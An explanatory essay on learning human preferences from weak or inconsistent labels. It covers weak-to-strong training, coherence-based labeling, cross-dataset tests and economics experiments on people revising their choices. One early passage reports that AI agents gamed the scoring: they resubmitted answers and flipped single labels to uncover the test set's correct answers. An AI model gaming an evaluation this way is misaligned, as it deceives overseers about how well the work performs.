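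The second method applies Bayes' rule. Suppose the student's own view gives the reply that quotes 30 days an 80% chance of being better, and the method estimates that the supervisor is right about such pairs 70% of the time. When the supervisor picks the other reply, the odds in favour of the 30-day reply are

(0.8 / 0.2) × (0.3 / 0.7) ≈ 1.7

This is a probability of 63%, so the method overrules the supervisor and corrects the refund error. The same calculation would overrule the supervisor's dislike of first names if the student gave replies that use them an 80% chance of being better.

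The third method could fail in the opposite way. The supervisor rejects every paraphrase of the 30-day reply, so those labels match their neighbours and the method would tend to keep them.

Wen and colleagues let the agents submit answers for scoring as often as they liked. Some agents tried many random seeds and kept the one that scored highest. Others changed one answer at a time and checked whether PGR rose, which revealed the correct label. Anthropic disqualified the hacks it detected, but repeated scoring can still favour methods that happen to suit the test set.

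Results on new tasks are therefore stronger evidence that the methods work. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code, the latter about twice the human baseline. A second method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's first guesses, which were much weaker on code. The gold labels for both tasks recorded whether an answer was correct, so these results concern factual errors, not values.

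Anthropic also tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system and a dataset of preferences about helpful chat replies. Accuracy rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary calls the method the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as the one based on estimated error rates, which had scored 0.78. The test therefore doesn't show how the 0.97 method would perform in production.

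Wen and colleagues blame a weak signal from the student, which barely favoured either reply when asked to pick A or B in a single word. In the calculation above, a student that gives each reply a 50% chance of being better adds nothing, so the supervisor's label is left unchanged. They suspect that letting the student reason before choosing would draw out clearer views, but they hadn't tried it.

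### Training without human labels

Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* introduced in June 2025, takes reliance on the student's own judgment to its limit. It ignores the supervisor's labels and searches for a set of labels that fit together according to the pretrained model:

score = α × (how well the other labels predict each label) − number of contradictions

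The first part is the sum of the log probabilities the model assigns to each label given all the others, weighted by α. Two comparisons contradict each other if A beats B in one and B beats A in the other.

Suppose the shop has one pair of replies about refunds and one about delivery times, each with an accurate and an inaccurate reply. If both accurate replies are labeled better, the model might give each label a 90% chance given the other, for a score of 2 × log 0.9, or about −0.2. If the accurate reply is labeled better in only one pair, each label might have a 10% chance given the other, for a score of about −4.6. Labeling both inaccurate replies as better is also coherent, but the model might treat that pattern as less likely and give each label a 70% chance, for a score of about −0.7.

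The search starts with eight random labels. At each step it picks an item, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability given the other labels, and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck in a local optimum.

| Task | Whose standard the test uses | Accuracy with ICM | Accuracy with external labels |
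|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | The benchmark's correct answers | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | The benchmark's solutions, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet checking the steps | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca (helpful and harmless replies) | The majority of four people | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per item) |

On Alpaca, ICM predicted the majority's preferences better than training on individual people's labels did. Some of what it left out was surely random error, but some may have been individual taste.

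The researchers also used a version of ICM to label 5,000 comparisons, trained a reward model on those labels, and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. This assistant's average score from Anthropic's production reward model matched that of an assistant trained with production-grade human labels. It scored higher on chat and safety but lower on mathematics and code. The result shows that a pretrained model already contains much of what the production reward model rewards.

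ICM failed the earlier test with poems about the sun because nobody had told the model about that preference. The researchers conclude that the method can't draw out a concept unless it is already salient to the model. They suggest that people write down principles, let ICM label which replies follow them, and check that the model has understood the principles as intended. This could work for the refund policy, but the supervisor can't write down what makes a reply considerate, so the student still needs the supervisor's choices.

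*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why such methods can work. It treats coherence as a preference for behaviour with a short description, and proves that this preference is the best way to constrain a student that learns from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. If description length is measured using the pretrained model, a taste that many people share should have a shorter description than one supervisor's private taste.

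Coherence also doesn't show whether a question has an answer. Canavan and colleagues tested methods on a mix of solutions to mathematics problems and political claims about what people ought to do. A good method would judge the solutions confidently and give the political claims scores near the middle. None of the methods did this reliably, including a stand-in for ICM that needs less compute. A student could therefore form a firm preference on a matter about which its supervisor has no opinion.

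### What survives a change of dataset

If a student has learned what people value, its judgments should also be accurate on comparisons that other people made. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained supervisors and students on one preference dataset and tested them on others of the same broad kind. They used a pair of Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters and a pair of Qwen models with 1.7 and 8 billion.

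| Dataset | What the gold labels record |
|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful and Anthropic Harmless | People's choices between two replies |
| HelpSteer3 | Graded preferences from several annotators |
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4's ratings on several criteria |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Preferences for safer replies over less safe ones |
| RAIL | Scores on several criteria for responsible AI |

A student that matches UltraFeedback's gold labels has recovered the opinions of another AI model.

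Students that beat their supervisors on one dataset sometimes failed to do so on another. A Llama student trained on Anthropic Harmless beat its supervisor by 3.1 points on that dataset and also beat its ceiling model, but only tied with its supervisor on RAIL. The next table shows the accuracy of Llama models trained on HelpSteer3. Its last row shows the accuracy of a large model trained on the gold labels of each test dataset.

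| Model | HelpSteer3 | Anthropic Helpful | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor | 74.0% | 53.0% | 63.9% |
| Student, ordinary training | 75.7% | 54.4% | 68.7% |
| Student, with anchoring | 77.6% | 61.2% | 71.8% |
| Ceiling model (HelpSteer3 gold labels) | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Large model trained on the test dataset | 79.3% | 72.6% | 77.3% |

The ordinary student is barely better than guessing on Anthropic Helpful, about 18 points behind a model trained on that dataset. But the ceiling model, which was trained without weak labels, is also almost 12 points behind. So most of the gap comes from the difference between the datasets, and weak labels account for less than 7 points.

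The same holds across all the experiments. On unfamiliar datasets, ordinary students scored an average of 6.4 points below a model trained on the test dataset, and students trained on gold labels still scored 5.2 points below it. Students generally kept their lead over their supervisors. Averaged across the reported results, ordinary students led by about 1.2 points on the dataset they had trained on and by 2.4 on the others. The stronger conclusion from this study is that "helpful" and "harmless" mean different things in different datasets. The datasets also differ in their prompts, reply lengths and writing styles, so differences in values are only one possible reason students scored lower than the model trained on the test dataset.

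Le and colleagues suspected that weak labels pull the student's internal representations toward features peculiar to one dataset. Their remedy, representation anchoring, keeps a frozen copy of the pretrained student and penalises the trained one for drifting away from it:

loss = mismatch with the weak labels + λ × average squared distance between the two models' activations

The anchoring penalty applies only to the last-layer activations for the reply. A small λ worked best, because a large one stopped the student from learning the task. Across all datasets, anchoring cut the average loss due to weak labels from 1.15 points to 0.23. Stopping early or training fewer parameters gave smaller gains in the Llama test on HelpSteer3. Penalising changes to the student's weights did better than anchoring on UltraFeedback, but worse on the other two datasets.

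Anchoring sometimes lowered accuracy. A Qwen student trained on HelpSteer3 scored 56.8% on Anthropic Helpful with anchoring and 59.4% without it, and no choice of anchoring strength or layer fixed this. Even the ceiling model, at 58.4%, did worse on Anthropic Helpful than the small supervisor. When the Llama student trained on Anthropic Helpful, anchoring lowered its accuracy on HelpSteer3 from 68.9% to 66.3%.

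The study also shows how PGR can break down. One Qwen student, trained on PKU-SafeRLHF with the confidence loss, had a PGR of 1,537.5%. Its supervisor scored 87.97%, the ceiling model 88.05% and the student 89.20%, so

PGR = (89.20 − 87.97) / (88.05 − 87.97) = 1.23 / 0.08 ≈ 15.4

The test contained 1,222 pairs, so the gap between supervisor and ceiling was about one pair, and the student's gain was about 15. The ceiling model's accuracy varied between training runs with a standard deviation of 0.42 points. PGR would have been about 250% if the ceiling had scored one standard deviation higher, and about −360% if it had scored one lower. The same student did slightly worse than its supervisor on Anthropic Harmless. PGR is informative only when the ceiling is well above the supervisor, which is one reason Anthropic chose two models far apart.

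### How training on one value affects others

Training a model on labels about one value can also change how it acts on values the labels never mention. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, tried to predict these side effects before training. They took 66 values from Anthropic's constitution for Claude and trained four base models on 49 of them, one value at a time. Some models learned from preference pairs and others from example replies.

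The values were written descriptions, and a language model judged how well the trained models followed them in scenarios where two values conflicted, so no individual's preferences served as the gold standard. The score is the change in how often a model follows a value after training, divided by the largest change possible in that direction. If a model follows a value in 60% of scenarios and training on a different value raises this to 80%, the score is +0.5. If training lowers it to 30%, the score is −0.5.

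The researchers then tested whether similar values affect one another more. Similarity measured from the written descriptions had almost no relation to the side effects (rank correlation 0.05). The best methods, which used the model's internal activations while it applied each value, reached 0.45. The maximum possible was about 0.89, because the effect of training between two values depends on which one is trained, and a similarity score is the same in both directions.

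Similarity between example replies also predicted side effects much better than similarity between descriptions, even when both were measured with the same text-comparison model. This suggests that a value's name leaves out much of what a student learns from examples of it. That is encouraging for tacit preferences, because the supervisor provides choices without describing the preference behind them. But a model wrote these examples from named values, so they reflect the model's idea of each value rather than a person's unstated idea of it.

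The supervisor's labels might reward considerate replies without including any pairs about refunds, so training on them could have side effects that matter for the shop. Liu and colleagues cite earlier work in which training models to be more empathetic made them more likely to promote conspiracy theories or give problematic advice. A student trained to be considerate might similarly start agreeing with customers who misremember the refund limit, although the supervisor never labeled such a reply as better.

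Some combinations of values were also easier to dislodge than others. The researchers trained a Qwen model on 64 different sets of six values, then inserted a reply that violated those values into a conversation and checked whether the model returned to them. Models trained on values with similar activations returned more often (rank correlation 0.43), while similarity between the written descriptions had no clear relation to the result. If this extends to people's own values, a student model may be easier to dislodge from an unusual combination than from a common one, even with the same number of labels for each.

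## What people change when shown their own inconsistent choices

The supervisor's late-shift labels count as errors only if the supervisor would change them after seeing them beside the morning labels. Economists have run similar tests with choices about money. They usually infer people's preferences from their choices, so conflicting choices pose the same problem for them as conflicting labels do for a student model.

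### How economists check choices for consistency

Economists call this kind of inference revealed preference. Someone who buys one basket of goods when they could have afforded another reveals that they like the first at least as much. If the other basket was cheaper, and they always want more of the goods, they reveal that they prefer the one they bought.

Suppose a shopper spends $10 on fruit on each of two days.

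| Day | Price of an apple | Price of a pear | Basket bought for $10 | Cost of the other day's basket |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 4 pears | $8 |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 4 apples, 2 pears | $8 |

On each day, the shopper could have bought the other day's basket and kept $2, so they seem to prefer Monday's basket on Monday and Tuesday's on Tuesday. If they always prefer more fruit to less, no stable ranking of the baskets can explain both purchases.

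The generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) forbids such cycles, however many purchases they involve. If a chain of purchases reveals that basket A is at least as good as basket B, the shopper must never buy B when A would have cost less. Afriat's index measures how far a shopper's choices are from satisfying GARP. Suppose a basket counts as affordable only if it costs no more than a certain share of the budget. The index is the largest share at which the cycles disappear. A perfectly consistent shopper scores 1, and the fruit shopper scores 0.8.

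Letting people revise their choices can make those choices more consistent. *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) reviews an experiment by Breig and Feldman in which people made 25 risky choices twice and could then change some of them. Their average score on a version of Afriat's index, which measures consistency, rose from 0.676 to 0.761.

Labels have no prices, so the test only looks for cycles, such as preferring reply A to B, B to C and C to A. A reward model gives each reply a single score and can't represent a cycle. If it sees each of these labels once, the best fit is three equal scores, which is also what it would learn from someone with no preference. The false refund labels contain no cycles, so this test would miss them.

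### Three rules for conflicting choices

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep only the rankings that no choice contradicts. Under their rule, warm replies rank above formal ones if the supervisor never picks a formal reply when a warm one is available. The analyst must first decide which choice situations count, and which features of a situation, such as the time of day, don't affect how good an option is.

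These rankings can't form a cycle. Suppose A ranked above B, B above C and C above A, and the supervisor had to choose from all three. Whichever reply they picked, one ranked above it would have been available, but under the rule a reply is never chosen when one ranked above it is available. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that any other rule that never overrules a choice ranks fewer pairs.

Rubinstein and Salant (2012), in *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, assume that a person has one underlying preference, which some cognitive process distorts differently in different circumstances. The analyst specifies the process and works backwards to the preference.

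To compare the two rules, suppose the supervisor ranks three replies to a complaint about a late parcel. The order is warm, formal, brisk in the morning and brisk, warm, formal on the late shift.

| Rule | Added assumption | Ranking it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Bernheim and Rangel | Both shifts count | Warm above formal, with brisk unranked |
| Bernheim and Rangel | Only the morning counts | Warm, formal, brisk |
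| Rubinstein and Salant | Each shift swaps at most one pair of neighbours in the true ranking | Warm, brisk, formal |
| Rubinstein and Salant | The morning is accurate and the late shift lifts brisk two places | Warm, formal, brisk |

If both shifts count, Bernheim and Rangel's rule allows the student to write a warm or a brisk reply, but not a formal one. Warm is best at every hour under both models of distortion, but brisk beats formal under only one of them. Both models fit the labels perfectly, as we would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem.

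No label contradicts the supervisor's mistaken 14-day refund limit, so Bernheim and Rangel's rule keeps it unless the analyst excludes choices made under a false belief. A model of distortion could correct the limit, but only if the analyst already suspects that the supervisor is misinformed.

In *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, Goldin and Reck (2018) infer preferences from people whose choices stay the same however the options are presented. In their example, an internet company wants to use customers' data to target advertising. 40% of customers allow it when they have to opt in, and 65% allow it when they have to opt out.

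Goldin and Reck assume that each customer sees a version at random, that nobody rejects an option because it is the default, and that people who would choose the same way under both versions want what they choose. The 40% who opt in would then allow it under either version, and the 35% who opt out would refuse under either. Together they make up 75% of customers, and 53% of them (40/75) want to allow it. The other 25% follow the default, so we can't tell from their choices what they want. Support among all customers could be from 40% to 65%.

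Treating the steady customers as typical would narrow that range but could mislead. In data on a workplace pension plan, Goldin and Reck found that employees who were more sensitive to the default were also more likely to want to enrol. Counting only the employees who chose the same option whatever the default would therefore have understated support for the plan.

A developer with many raters could use this method to estimate how many prefer warm replies regardless of the hour. It would reveal little about a supervisor who switches, because it uses only the choices of people who don't switch. It also fails when people make the same mistake under every version, as the supervisor does with refunds.

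### When people break a rule they endorse

An analyst can also ask people which of their conflicting choices they stand by. *When Choices Are Mistakes* (Nielsen and Rehbeck, 2022) did this with 110 people, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University. It counted a choice as a mistake if the choice broke a rule and the person would not keep it after understanding the conflict.

Participants first saw general rules for choosing between lotteries, such as transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C should prefer A to C. For each rule, they decided whether to let it determine their choices or to choose for themselves. They then made 33 choices between lotteries that the researchers had picked because people often break the rules on them. Finally, participants saw each conflict between their choices and a rule they had endorsed. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or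 leave everything alone. Any decision could determine their payment, so careless answers could cost them money.

The researchers also offered the opposite of each rule, such as preferring C to A in the transitivity example. Someone who wanted to please the experimenter, or to avoid deciding, would have reason to accept these too. Participants accepted the ordinary rules about 85% of the time and the opposite ones about 10%. But people who endorsed an ordinary rule broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for people who hadn't endorsed it, a difference that could be chance.

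| Rule | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the same way when the same options return | 52 | 79% | 0% | 13% |
| Keep the same favourite when another option is removed | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Transitivity | 41 | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Ignore a part that both lotteries share | 22 | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Independence: mixing the same lottery into both options changes nothing | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
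| Dominance: take the lottery with better odds of the higher prizes | 194 | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| All six rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| All six opposite rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

In the remaining cases, participants changed both the choices and the rule, or changed their choices but still broke the rule.

People who resolved a conflict with an ordinary rule changed their choices to fit it 79% of the time, compared with 36% for the opposite rules. Some people seem to follow whatever rule is on the screen, but this can't explain most of the revisions. People left 31% of their first conflicts unresolved and 40% of their last. Tiredness may explain this increase, but it could also be chance.

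An online follow-up with 500 people gave weaker support. It tested only independence. People changed their choices in 31% of conflicts with the rule and 31% of conflicts with its opposite, so for this rule, changing a choice is poor evidence that the original was a mistake. Participants who did worse on a test of careful reasoning were about twice as likely to change their choices as to drop the rule, while those who did better were about equally likely to do either. Nielsen and Rehbeck attribute much of the difference from the laboratory results to less attentive participants.

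The evidence is better for the simple rules, which are also the most relevant to labeling. One such rule is to choose the same way when the same options return. Showing the supervisor the same pair of replies at two different hours tests this rule, and laboratory participants who broke it changed their choices 79% of the time. But two identical lotteries are the same option, whereas a supervisor might think a customer who writes late needs a different reply.

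### Reconsidering choices without a stated rule

Benjamin and colleagues showed people their conflicting choices without first asking them to endorse a rule. They gave 596 Cornell students 37 hypothetical choices between retirement investments. Under expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, some of these choices were the same choice in different forms. For example, one screen might show a 50% chance followed by another 50% chance, and another the combined 25% chance.

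The students then saw pairs of their answers on one screen and said whether it made sense to choose differently in the two situations. They could keep conflicting answers, change either one to remove the conflict, or reverse both. If their choices formed a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, they could also rank the options. Two to four weeks later, 237 students repeated the whole procedure.

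| Measure, for the 237 students who returned | Before any review | After the last review |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts between forms, as a share of those possible | 22.4% | 8.4% |
| Cycles, as a share of those possible | 38.1% | 5.3% |
| Students with no conflicts between forms | 4.0% | 33.8% |

About half of the pairs that students reviewed already agreed. Students changed only 1.9% of these, compared with 46.0% of the conflicting pairs, so they weren't simply changing answers because they were asked to look again. They may still have wanted to seem consistent, since the screen told them when their answers conflicted. When asked for their reasons, about 1% of those who revised a conflict said they had chosen what they thought the experimenters wanted, compared with 3% of those who didn't revise.

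One kind of conflict did not become less common. According to the theory, an option that someone has already given up should not affect their next choice. Students broke this rule in 13.9% of possible cases at the start and 14.2% at the end. Benjamin and colleagues suggest that some students may really care about what they gave up.

Benjamin and colleagues also compared the two sessions to check whether students were doing more than making their answers consistent. If students were uncovering stable preferences, their final answers should agree across sessions more than their initial answers did. Agreement rose from 68.1% for initial answers to 72.2% for final answers, and from 72.5% to 77.7% among students who saw the same sums of money both times. This supports the idea of stable preferences, but the increase is small compared with the fall in conflicts within sessions. Some students may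 have settled on a consistent set of answers that they wouldn't have reached on another day.

The students' reasons are consistent with both explanations. They attributed 45.7% of their revisions to a mistake in their first choice and another 38.4% to the questions having changed what they wanted. Benjamin and colleagues interpret the second reason as coming to understand a preference better, but students would also give it if the questions had helped create the preference. When students kept conflicting choices, they said 56.8% of the time that the situations differed enough to justify them.

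A supervisor's late-shift labels could fall into any of these groups. If looking at the labels changed what the supervisor wanted, the new answer can guide future replies but is poor evidence of what the supervisor meant by the old labels.

Benjamin and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that treats every departure from a standard pattern of risk-taking as error. The variance of these errors fell by about 70%, while the average attitude to risk didn't clearly change. This looks more like the removal of random error (e in the label formula) than the correction of a distortion (d) that pushed everyone the same way.

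People also become somewhat more consistent through repetition. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), the share of people who broke the independence rule fell from 32% in the first of five rounds to 25% in the last, and the share who broke dominance fell from 7% to 3%. But in every round, 15–16% of people declined to choose at least once, which a labeling task that forces a choice would not record.

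### Breaking a rule on purpose

People may accept a rule more readily if they don't see the case against it. In *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026) built on Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment but used lotteries that gave people a reason to break the rules. In one problem, a random draw decided which column paid out.

| Chance of this column | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
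|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery 1 | €0 | €30 | €9 | €0 |
| Lottery 2 | €9 | €9 | €0 | €30 |

Both lotteries offer a 20% chance of €30, but Lottery 1 has a 42% chance of €9 and Lottery 2 only 38%, so Lottery 1 is the better choice under the dominance rule. But if the outcome falls in the last column, someone who picked Lottery 1 gets nothing and sees that Lottery 2 would have paid €30. A person who wants to avoid that regret might knowingly choose Lottery 2.

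Herweg and colleagues dropped the opposite rules, whose presence may have made the ordinary ones look more attractive by comparison. They also had participants review all the choices related to a rule together, including those consistent with it. Endorsement ranged from about 40% to 83% across rules, compared with 82–90% in the original experiment.

The main analysis covered 237 people and four rules, for a total of 948 cases. In 59% of them, people never broke the rule. Another 25% were clear violations, and the rest were hard to interpret. Herweg and colleagues classified 70% of the clear violations as intentional, because the person kept breaking the rule and didn't endorse it at the end. They classified the other 30% as mistakes, because the person endorsed the rule and corrected the violation. Dominance was the only rule for which mistakes were about as common as intentional violations.

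The two experiments could be biased in different directions. Nielsen and Rehbeck offered revisions only to people who had endorsed a rule, which left out those who had rejected it. Herweg and colleagues included those people, but someone who didn't endorse a rule and then left every answer unchanged, perhaps from boredom, would count as breaking it on purpose.

A trainer who wants the supervisor's own verdict should probably avoid presenting a conflict as an error. Showing the warm and brisk labels under the heading "tone should not depend on the hour" invites the supervisor to agree with the heading. The trainer could also give a reason for an exception, for instance that late customers are often in a hurry.

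Benjamin and colleagues describe a 1974 experiment by Slovic and Tversky in which people rated arguments against the independence rule as more convincing than arguments for it. But in one of the two problems, most of them still followed the rule.

### What people click and what they say they want

Companies that run online feeds often use clicks, replies and time spent as evidence of what users want. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan model users who make impulsive choices that conflict with their own longer-term wishes. Even a company that cares only about its users' welfare can then misjudge what they want if it observes only their engagement.

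Suppose a user gets 5 units of value from the best posts in a feed, but each post they scroll past takes time worth 0.1 units. At 20 posts a day, they gain 3 units. A more compelling feed keeps them for 40 posts, and the gain falls to 1. At 55 posts, they lose 0.5 and eventually delete the app. The company would have seen engagement rise steadily until the user left. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan's model also produces this pattern.

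In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2025), Smitha Milli and colleagues compared what Twitter users engaged with to what they said they wanted. Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed users more emotionally charged posts and more hostility toward political opponents than a chronological feed did. Users said they did not prefer the political posts that the engagement-based ranking selected. Ranking posts by users' stated preferences reduced the anger and hostility but may have reinforced echo chambers, in which people mostly see views they share.

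Both clicks and statements can misrepresent what a person prefers. Someone may click on a post out of habit, or because it is at the top of the screen. When asked what they want, they may describe the reader they would like to be, or misjudge what draws them in, as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers did. A user who says they want less politics but reads every post about a local election may care about the election more than their answer suggests.

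Ferreira's *Which choices merit deference* examines two ways of deciding which choices to trust. The first is to trust choices that stay the same across settings and over time, and the second is to trust choices people make after rational deliberation. The first would keep the false refund rule, and the second might reject the supervisor's preference for considerate replies.

Ferreira has also defended a third standard, confirmed choices, which are choices people say they would want to make again. A feed's operators could ask users whether they would repeat last night's hour of scrolling, and a trainer could ask the supervisor whether they would label a pair the same way tomorrow. The supervisor could say yes without giving a reason, so this standard can include tacit preferences. But it still depends on what people say, and it wouldn't catch the refund error.

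### Whether there is an inner rational agent to find

Correcting people's choices may wrongly assume that they have stable underlying preferences. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object to economists who treat inconsistent choices as mistakes and try to reconstruct what people would have chosen if they had reasoned correctly. In their view, these economists assume that each person has an inner rational agent with stable preferences, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its decisions.

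Removing errors of reasoning doesn't guarantee a stable preference. A supervisor with perfect information, unlimited attention and no trouble with logic might still like warm replies in the morning and brisk ones late in the day, just as someone might enjoy different music at different hours. Their reasoning would contain no error to correct, so the conflict would remain. An economist who insists that one of the preferences must be the real one has added a consistency requirement that the supervisor may not share.

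The objection applies most directly to Rubinstein and Salant, who assume a single underlying preference. Goldin and Reck similarly assume that people who follow the default have a preference that the default doesn't change. Bernheim and Rangel avoid such an assumption by defining welfare through choices alone, but their rule then gives no guidance on choosing between warm and brisk replies.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman, whom Benjamin and colleagues cite, has a good reply. He sees a purified preference as "an account, which the agent can affirm or dispute", of what matters most to them, and not as something a hidden agent inside them must have held all along. The supervisor could affirm that warmth matters at every hour, or dispute this and say that tone should depend on the hour.

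This reply gives the person's verdict more weight than the consistency of their choices. A student could propose a consistent account of the supervisor's preferences, but it shouldn't treat that account as the answer. Verdicts, like choices, can also depend on how the student asks, and Hausman's view doesn't determine which verdict the student should follow when they differ.

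## Predicting and drawing out preferences people have not stated

A student that proposes an account of what its supervisor wants has to predict choices the supervisor hasn't made yet. Long before language models existed, psychologists tested this kind of prediction by fitting simple formulas to experts' judgments. The formulas were often more accurate than the experts they copied.

### When a model of a judge beats the judge

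Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, reanalysed ratings by 29 clinical psychologists, who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic. The psychologists saw only each patient's 11 scores on a personality questionnaire. For each psychologist, Goldberg found the weighted sum of the scores that best matched that person's ratings, without using the patients' real diagnoses. Yet for 25 of the 29 psychologists, the formula's ratings correlated better with the diagnoses than the psychologist's own ratings did. The average correlation was 0.31 for the formulas and 0.28 for the psychologists. When Goldberg built the formulas from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

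This method is called judgmental bootstrapping. Goldberg's explanation was that people get bored, tired and distracted, so they rate the same evidence differently on different days, while a formula always gives it the same rating. An equation from research on judgment shows what the formula gains and loses:

judge's accuracy = G × P × C + leftover

G is how closely the judge's weights match the best possible weights, P is how well the best weights predict the diagnosis, and C is how consistently the judge applies their own weights. The leftover is whatever the judge gets right that a weighted sum can't capture. With Goldberg's averages,

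psychologist: 0.68 × 0.46 × 0.77 + 0.05 ≈ 0.29

formula: 0.68 × 0.46 ≈ 0.31

The formula gains accuracy by being perfectly consistent but loses the leftover. It keeps the judge's wrong weights, so G does not change. With the best weights, it would have reached 0.46. Goldberg quotes a 1965 warning by Cronbach and Gleser that if judges share a misconception about the evidence, a model of them will reproduce it. A formula fitted to the shop supervisor's labels would likewise keep the 14-day refund limit.

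Averaging the psychologists' ratings worked better than modeling each psychologist separately. The average of all 29 ratings correlated with the diagnoses at 0.35, while a formula fitted to that average correlated at 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, as it does with repeated labels, so the formula could remove little more.

The usual explanation for these results, described by Dawes (1979) in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, is that a formula extracts the judge's underlying policy from behaviour that varies with context. If so, the judge's weights should predict the outcome better than arbitrary ones. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan had tested this by drawing 10,000 sets of random weights for each of five tasks, fixing only whether each piece of evidence counted for or against. The table gives average correlations with the true outcome.

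| Task | Judges | Models of the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judged in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Student grades, judged in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by university staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Values that experimenters gave to ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

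Random weights did about as well as the judges' own, and equal weights did better in every task. The judges' contribution was knowing which evidence to look at and whether each piece should raise or lower the prediction.

The bootstrapping experiments show that removing random error helps, but not that a model recovers one person's particular weights, because the tasks hardly depended on them. Any weights that predict a diagnosis are good weights for diagnosis. With values, the particular weights matter. If the supervisor cares much more about patience than about politeness, a student that weights the two equally hasn't learned the supervisor's idea of a considerate reply.

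Later reviews confirmed that models of judges outperform the judges themselves across many tasks. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, combined 78 papers covering 259 tasks and found an average correlation with the truth of 0.55 for judges and 0.64 for models of them. The advantage was smaller when the judges were experienced, or had to find the evidence themselves instead of receiving it as a list of numbers. It may therefore be smaller for considerateness, because the supervisor doesn't receive the evidence for it in that form.

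The review left out every study without an outside outcome to score against. *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) included a few tasks scored against a judgment, such as a doctor's opinion of how ill a patient was. Models beat judges by an average of 0.08 in the 33 tasks with an objective outcome and 0.03 in the four with a subjective one. With so few subjective tasks, the true difference there could easily be zero or negative. Even in those four tasks, the standard was someone else's opinion, not what the judge would have said on reflection.

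### Preferences that a weighted sum can't express

A formula can also misdescribe a supervisor whose judgments are consistent. Suppose the supervisor scores replies from 1 to 5 for accuracy and warmth, and thinks a reply is only as good as the lower of its two scores. A reply with 5 for accuracy and 2 for warmth is worth 2 to them, and a reply with 3 for both is worth 3. A formula that adds the two scores gives 7 and 6, so it picks the first reply when the supervisor prefers the second.

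Kitch and Shah (2026), in *Learning What Evaluators Value*, studied how badly a weighted sum of criterion scores can predict an evaluator's overall ratings. They assumed only that raising one score never makes the overall rating worse. They proved that for some preferences that meet this condition, the error of the best weighted sum, even with common extensions, is within a constant factor of the error from random guessing. The weights can also put the criteria in the wrong order of importance when the data contain too few examples of some combinations of scores.

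Their remedy fits the most accurate rule that satisfies the condition, with a penalty for departing from a weighted sum. They set the size of the penalty by testing the rule on held-out ratings. On hotel ratings, this cut the reducible error (the part a better model could remove) by up to 69% compared with a weighted sum. The improvement was modest compared with the noise in the ratings, so it would help more with understanding what guests value than with predicting any one rating. The condition won't always hold for taste, since a supervisor may like warmth but find gushing replies insincere.

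Kitch and Shah also applied the method to reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference. They learned how reviewers as a group turn scores for contribution, soundness and presentation into an overall rating, then compared each reviewer's rating with the one the group's rule implied. In a simplified model of the conference, replacing reviewers' ratings with the implied ones changed nearly 16% of paper decisions.

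They call the difference a bias, which is reasonable for a conference that wants to treat authors equally. But a student trying to learn one supervisor's values would be wrong to treat it as a bias. A reviewer who gives more weight to soundness than colleagues do may be applying a value that the reviewer would defend, just as the supervisor would defend their dislike of first names.

### Agreement with oneself as a yardstick

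Nobody can look up the true answer to a question of taste, so researchers often ask the person again later and count how often the two answers agree. If someone gives the same answer only 80% of the time, and a student model matches 75% of their answers, it would be unfair to count every mismatch as the model's error.

The person's own agreement is not a ceiling, though. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and a person gives their settled answer with probability s on each occasion, independently. Then

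agreement with oneself = s² + (1 − s)²

If s is 0.9, meaning the person gives their settled answer 90% of the time, they will give the same answer twice to a two-option question 82% of the time. A student that knows every settled answer would match 90% of what they say, because its answers don't vary. Goldberg's formulas outperformed the psychologists for the same reason.

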